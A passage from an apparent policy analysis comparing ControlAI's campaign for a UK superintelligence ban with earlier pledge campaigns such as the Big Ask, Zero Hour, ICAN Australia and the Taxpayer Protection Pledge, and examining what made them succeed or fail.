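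Savage, the bill's own sponsor, had asked that there be no vote, so it would be unfair to say that some 190 MPs broke their word. Nadia Whittome, a Labour co-sponsor, argued that forcing a vote would lose the concessions ministers were offering. Carla Denyer of the Green Party thought Savage had given up the vote for little more than a meeting. Zero Hour's *Climate and Nature Bill* lists what the campaign did win: an annual statement to Parliament on climate and nature, an agreement between two official advisory bodies to cooperate, and a strategy for involving the public. Afterwards, 106 MPs were still willing to sign a motion regretting that the bill had stalled.

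Downing Street opposed the bill on the grounds that Britain already had binding targets, including those in the Climate Change Act. Friends of the Earth's success had therefore made Zero Hour's task harder. An early, modest law on AI could likewise make a ban harder to win, which is one of the risks that worry Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI.

### A prime minister who signed

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017 for helping to bring about a UN treaty that bans nuclear weapons. It asks legislators around the world to pledge to work for their country's "signature and ratification" of the treaty. This pledge is a more definite commitment than ControlAI's UK statement because anyone can check whether a country has joined the treaty.

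Few endorsement campaigns have had as much support from a governing party as this one has in Australia. By July 2026, 120 of the 226 members of the federal parliament had signed, 96 of them from the ruling Labor Party, according to ICAN Australia's *Labor members call for ‘Relentless Government Leadership’ on Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese is one of them. In 2018, when Labor was in opposition, he moved the motion that committed the party to joining the treaty once in government. Labor took office in 2022 and has reaffirmed the promise several times, most recently at its July 2026 conference.

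Australia still hasn't signed the nuclear weapon ban treaty, but it sent an observer to the treaty's first review conference, which opened in New York on 30 November 2026. In *Deputy Speaker must take Australia to nuclear weapon ban treaty review*, Evans (2026) welcomed the choice of the deputy speaker, Sharon Claydon, as a sign that the government took the treaty seriously. Claydon has signed the pledge.

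The main obstacle to Australia signing the treaty is its alliance with the United States. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, a government defence review called American nuclear deterrence the country's best protection against the growing risk of nuclear escalation. The treaty forbids its members to encourage anyone to threaten to use nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with relying on an ally's nuclear threat for protection. In Australia the government decides whether to sign a treaty, so a majority of legislators can't force it to. An earlier list of 115 signatories, published by ICAN Australia, didn't include Penny Wong or Richard Marles. They became foreign minister and defence minister when Labor took office, and their departments would have to deal with the American reaction if Australia signed.

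The pledge may have had some smaller effects. Under Albanese, Australia has abstained on UN resolutions promoting the treaty instead of voting against them, according to the Japanese campaigner Kawasaki (2026), in *オーストラリアは下院副議長がオブザーバー参加*. Labor's 2018 commitment explains this at least as well as the pledge does, and their effects are hard to separate because the same people were behind both. At the 2026 conference, Labor MP Josh Wilson called for a parliamentary inquiry into joining the treaty. The resolution he submitted, which the conference passed, referred only to "engaging with" the treaty, although the promise to sign stayed in the party's platform.

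### The Taxpayer Protection Pledge

Americans for Tax Reform, led by Grover Norquist, has asked candidates since 1986 to promise in writing to oppose any increase in income tax rates and any net reduction in deductions and credits that isn't matched by cuts in tax rates. By 2012 about 280 members of Congress had signed, including nearly every Republican.

The pledge works differently from the other three. Candidates make the promise to their voters, in front of witnesses, usually while they are running for office and want support. The group publishes who has signed and tells voters who has broken the promise. In many districts Republicans almost always win, so a Republican's most dangerous opponent there is another Republican in the primary, the election that chooses the party's candidate. That rival can attack them for breaking the pledge or refusing to sign it. Bob Dole declined to sign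 during the 1988 presidential primaries and lost to George H. W. Bush, who had ruled out new taxes. Bush agreed to a tax rise in 1990 and lost the presidency two years later, though a recession also hurt him.

Political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling tested how voters react to such promises in *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments* (2012). In their survey experiments, a signed pledge made voters more confident that a candidate would oppose tax rises. Voters also judged politicians more harshly for breaking a signed pledge than for abandoning the same position without having signed. This supports the idea that politicians who sign risk losing more support if they change their minds, but the experiments didn't measure how members of Congress vote.

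That effect is much harder to isolate, because people who sign a promise not to raise taxes mostly didn't want to raise them anyway. Every Republican in Congress voted against President Clinton's tax rise in 1993, including Dole, who had not yet signed the pledge. Comparing signers with non-signers would exaggerate the pledge's effect if most non-signers were Democrats. It might also miss the effect if the pledge had made the whole Republican Party more hostile to taxes.

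The group that enforces a pledge can also interpret it loosely. On 1 January 2013, hours after a set of temporary tax cuts had expired, 85 House Republicans voted to restore them for most people but not for the highest earners, who ended up with a higher rate than in 2012. Americans for Tax Reform decided that this didn't violate its pledge, since the cuts had already lapsed. The group may have preferred a generous interpretation to announcing that dozens of signers had broken their promise and then failing to unseat them.

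### Was ControlAI faster than other campaigns?

lgonza and a co-author, who work with ControlAI through Torchbearer Community, compared it in 2026 with eight British campaigns, including the Big Ask and Zero Hour. They calculated that ControlAI had recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. By their count only the Big Ask and the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on leaving the EU, had been as fast.

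The rate depends heavily on which legislators the comparison counts and over what period. ControlAI's 125 supporters included 32 members of devolved legislatures and about as many peers as MPs, whereas the totals for the Big Ask and the People's Pledge included only MPs. The comparison also spreads the Big Ask's 412 signatures over the whole campaign's three and a half years, though all 412 MPs had signed within 18 months. The table corrects for both problems but keeps the comparison's starting date for ControlAI, December 2024.

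| Campaign | Endorsers a year, from the published totals | MPs a year, recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | About 33 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 118 | About 275 |

Counting only MPs puts ControlAI roughly level with Zero Hour and far behind the other two. This doesn't show that ControlAI campaigned poorly, because it started with an unfamiliar subject and no contacts. Climate change was already in the news in 2005, and Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch. An early day motion is also easier to sign than a statement about superintelligence. A reasonable change in the counting alters the ranking a lot, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well each campaign did.

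The efficiency figures have a similar weakness. lgonza and the co-author credit ControlAI with about 31 endorsements a year for each member of staff working on Parliament, and say that Zero Hour got fewer. But they estimate that Zero Hour had one or two such staff, which puts its figure between 22 and 45, so it could be higher than ControlAI's. Both figures also leave out unpaid work, by Zero Hour's roughly 75,000 registered supporters and by the people who emailed their MPs for ControlAI.

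lgonza and the co-author wanted variety in method, size and subject, and picked campaigns that were well known and relatively successful. These campaigns set a high standard for speed, but they can't show what distinguishes campaigns that work from those that don't. The sample also leaves out forgotten campaigns, some of which may have collected names just as quickly and achieved nothing.

Several of the eight weren't trying to do what ControlAI does, so comparing them by the number of names they collected is misleading. Greenpeace collected 223,737 pledges from voters. Results UK, a charity concerned with global poverty, helps to run cross-party groups of parliamentarians, whose members may just want to hear about the subject. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in two months, far more quickly than ControlAI recruited anyone, but councillors are much more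 numerous and have no say in foreign policy.

lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the requests differ and that signatures are not policy. They rate how much each campaign asked of its supporters, which is better than ignoring the difference, but they don't adjust the rates for it. A more useful comparison would take many campaigns that asked MPs for the same thing, such as support for a particular bill, and follow all of them for ten years.

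### What separated success from failure

Having a text ready was not enough to produce a law. Zero Hour had a complete bill, and Australia could join a treaty other countries had already negotiated. It did help Friends of the Earth, because when Miliband wanted to act quickly, he could ask his adviser to assess a specific proposal.

ControlAI has a draft bill too, but it runs to 42 clauses, while Williams's was two pages long. Williams left the difficult choices to ministers, who could adopt the idea and change the details without seeming to give in. ControlAI's draft lists forbidden capabilities and sets penalties of up to life imprisonment, which gives an undecided minister many things to object to. A short bill requiring the government to license the most powerful models would be easier to adopt and closer to what the UK signatories asked for. But it would let ministers set weak conditions,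 so the campaign would have to keep working on the details, as Friends of the Earth did for two years.

Of the three campaigns for new laws, only the Big Ask had government support. Governments in parliamentary systems control most of what passes, so this is close to restating the result, and it is more useful to ask why Labour gave in over climate change in 2006. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats had left Labour as the only main party without a climate bill. The bill also set targets for later governments to meet, so ministers could support it without immediately raising the price of petrol.

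Neither condition holds for a ban on superintelligence in Britain. In May 2026 ControlAI's list included only three Conservative MPs and one Liberal Democrat, so the government had little reason to fear that either party would promise stronger action than it did. The four Green MPs elected in 2024 had signed, and Labour loses votes to the Greens, but a Conservative leader's support would probably worry Labour more. A ban would also affect companies immediately, including Google DeepMind in London. Binding safety tests would cost the industry less, and the parties could more easily compete over them.

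The Australian case looks closest to a British ban, because both affect an ally's interests. Most leading AI companies are American, and Britain wants access to their models for defence and cyber security. A prime minister who privately agreed with ControlAI might still hesitate to offend Washington, as Albanese has over nuclear weapons. An international agreement that included the United States would remove much of this problem, but British MPs can't commit the United States to one.

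Breaking a promise did little political harm in Australia, because Labor voters who care about the treaty are unlikely to prefer the conservative opposition, which opposes joining it. In Britain, Labour MPs could expect more trouble for supporting Zero Hour's bill than for letting it drop, because of the threatened whip. Only the tax pledge made it reliably dangerous to go back on a signature, and it had the advantage that members could keep it by voting no.

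Signers of ControlAI's UK statement don't promise to do anything, so they can hardly break it. A stronger version would commit them to vote, for example, for a licence requirement or against any government that abandoned one, and the campaign would publish how each of them voted. Fewer people would sign, and ControlAI would also need supporters willing to change how they vote in elections over AI. That threat would be useless against peers, who are unelected. In the US, the AI industry and its investors raised large sums for the 2026 elections, so a legislator there may fear punishment for keeping such a promise as well as for breaking it.

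Signatures also lose their value when the signatories leave Parliament. The Conservative Environment Network, another of the eight campaigns, once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 remained after the 2024 election. Friends of the Earth avoided this problem because the Act passed in the same Parliament in which MPs signed its motion. Britain has to hold another general election by August 2029, and ControlAI will lose the signature of any MP who retires or is defeated. Most of its supporters in the Lords will still be there, but they can't keep a bill from failing in the Commons.

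Campaigns can reduce the loss by recruiting in every party and approaching new members soon after an election. They could also concentrate on opposition politicians who are likely to become ministers, since collective responsibility will stop most of them signing later. Promises made in opposition are easier to get, but also easier to abandon, because the politicians making them don't yet have to deal with the Treasury, the companies or the Americans. Labour promised binding AI rules before the 2024 election, and its MPs have been asking ministers to deliver them since.
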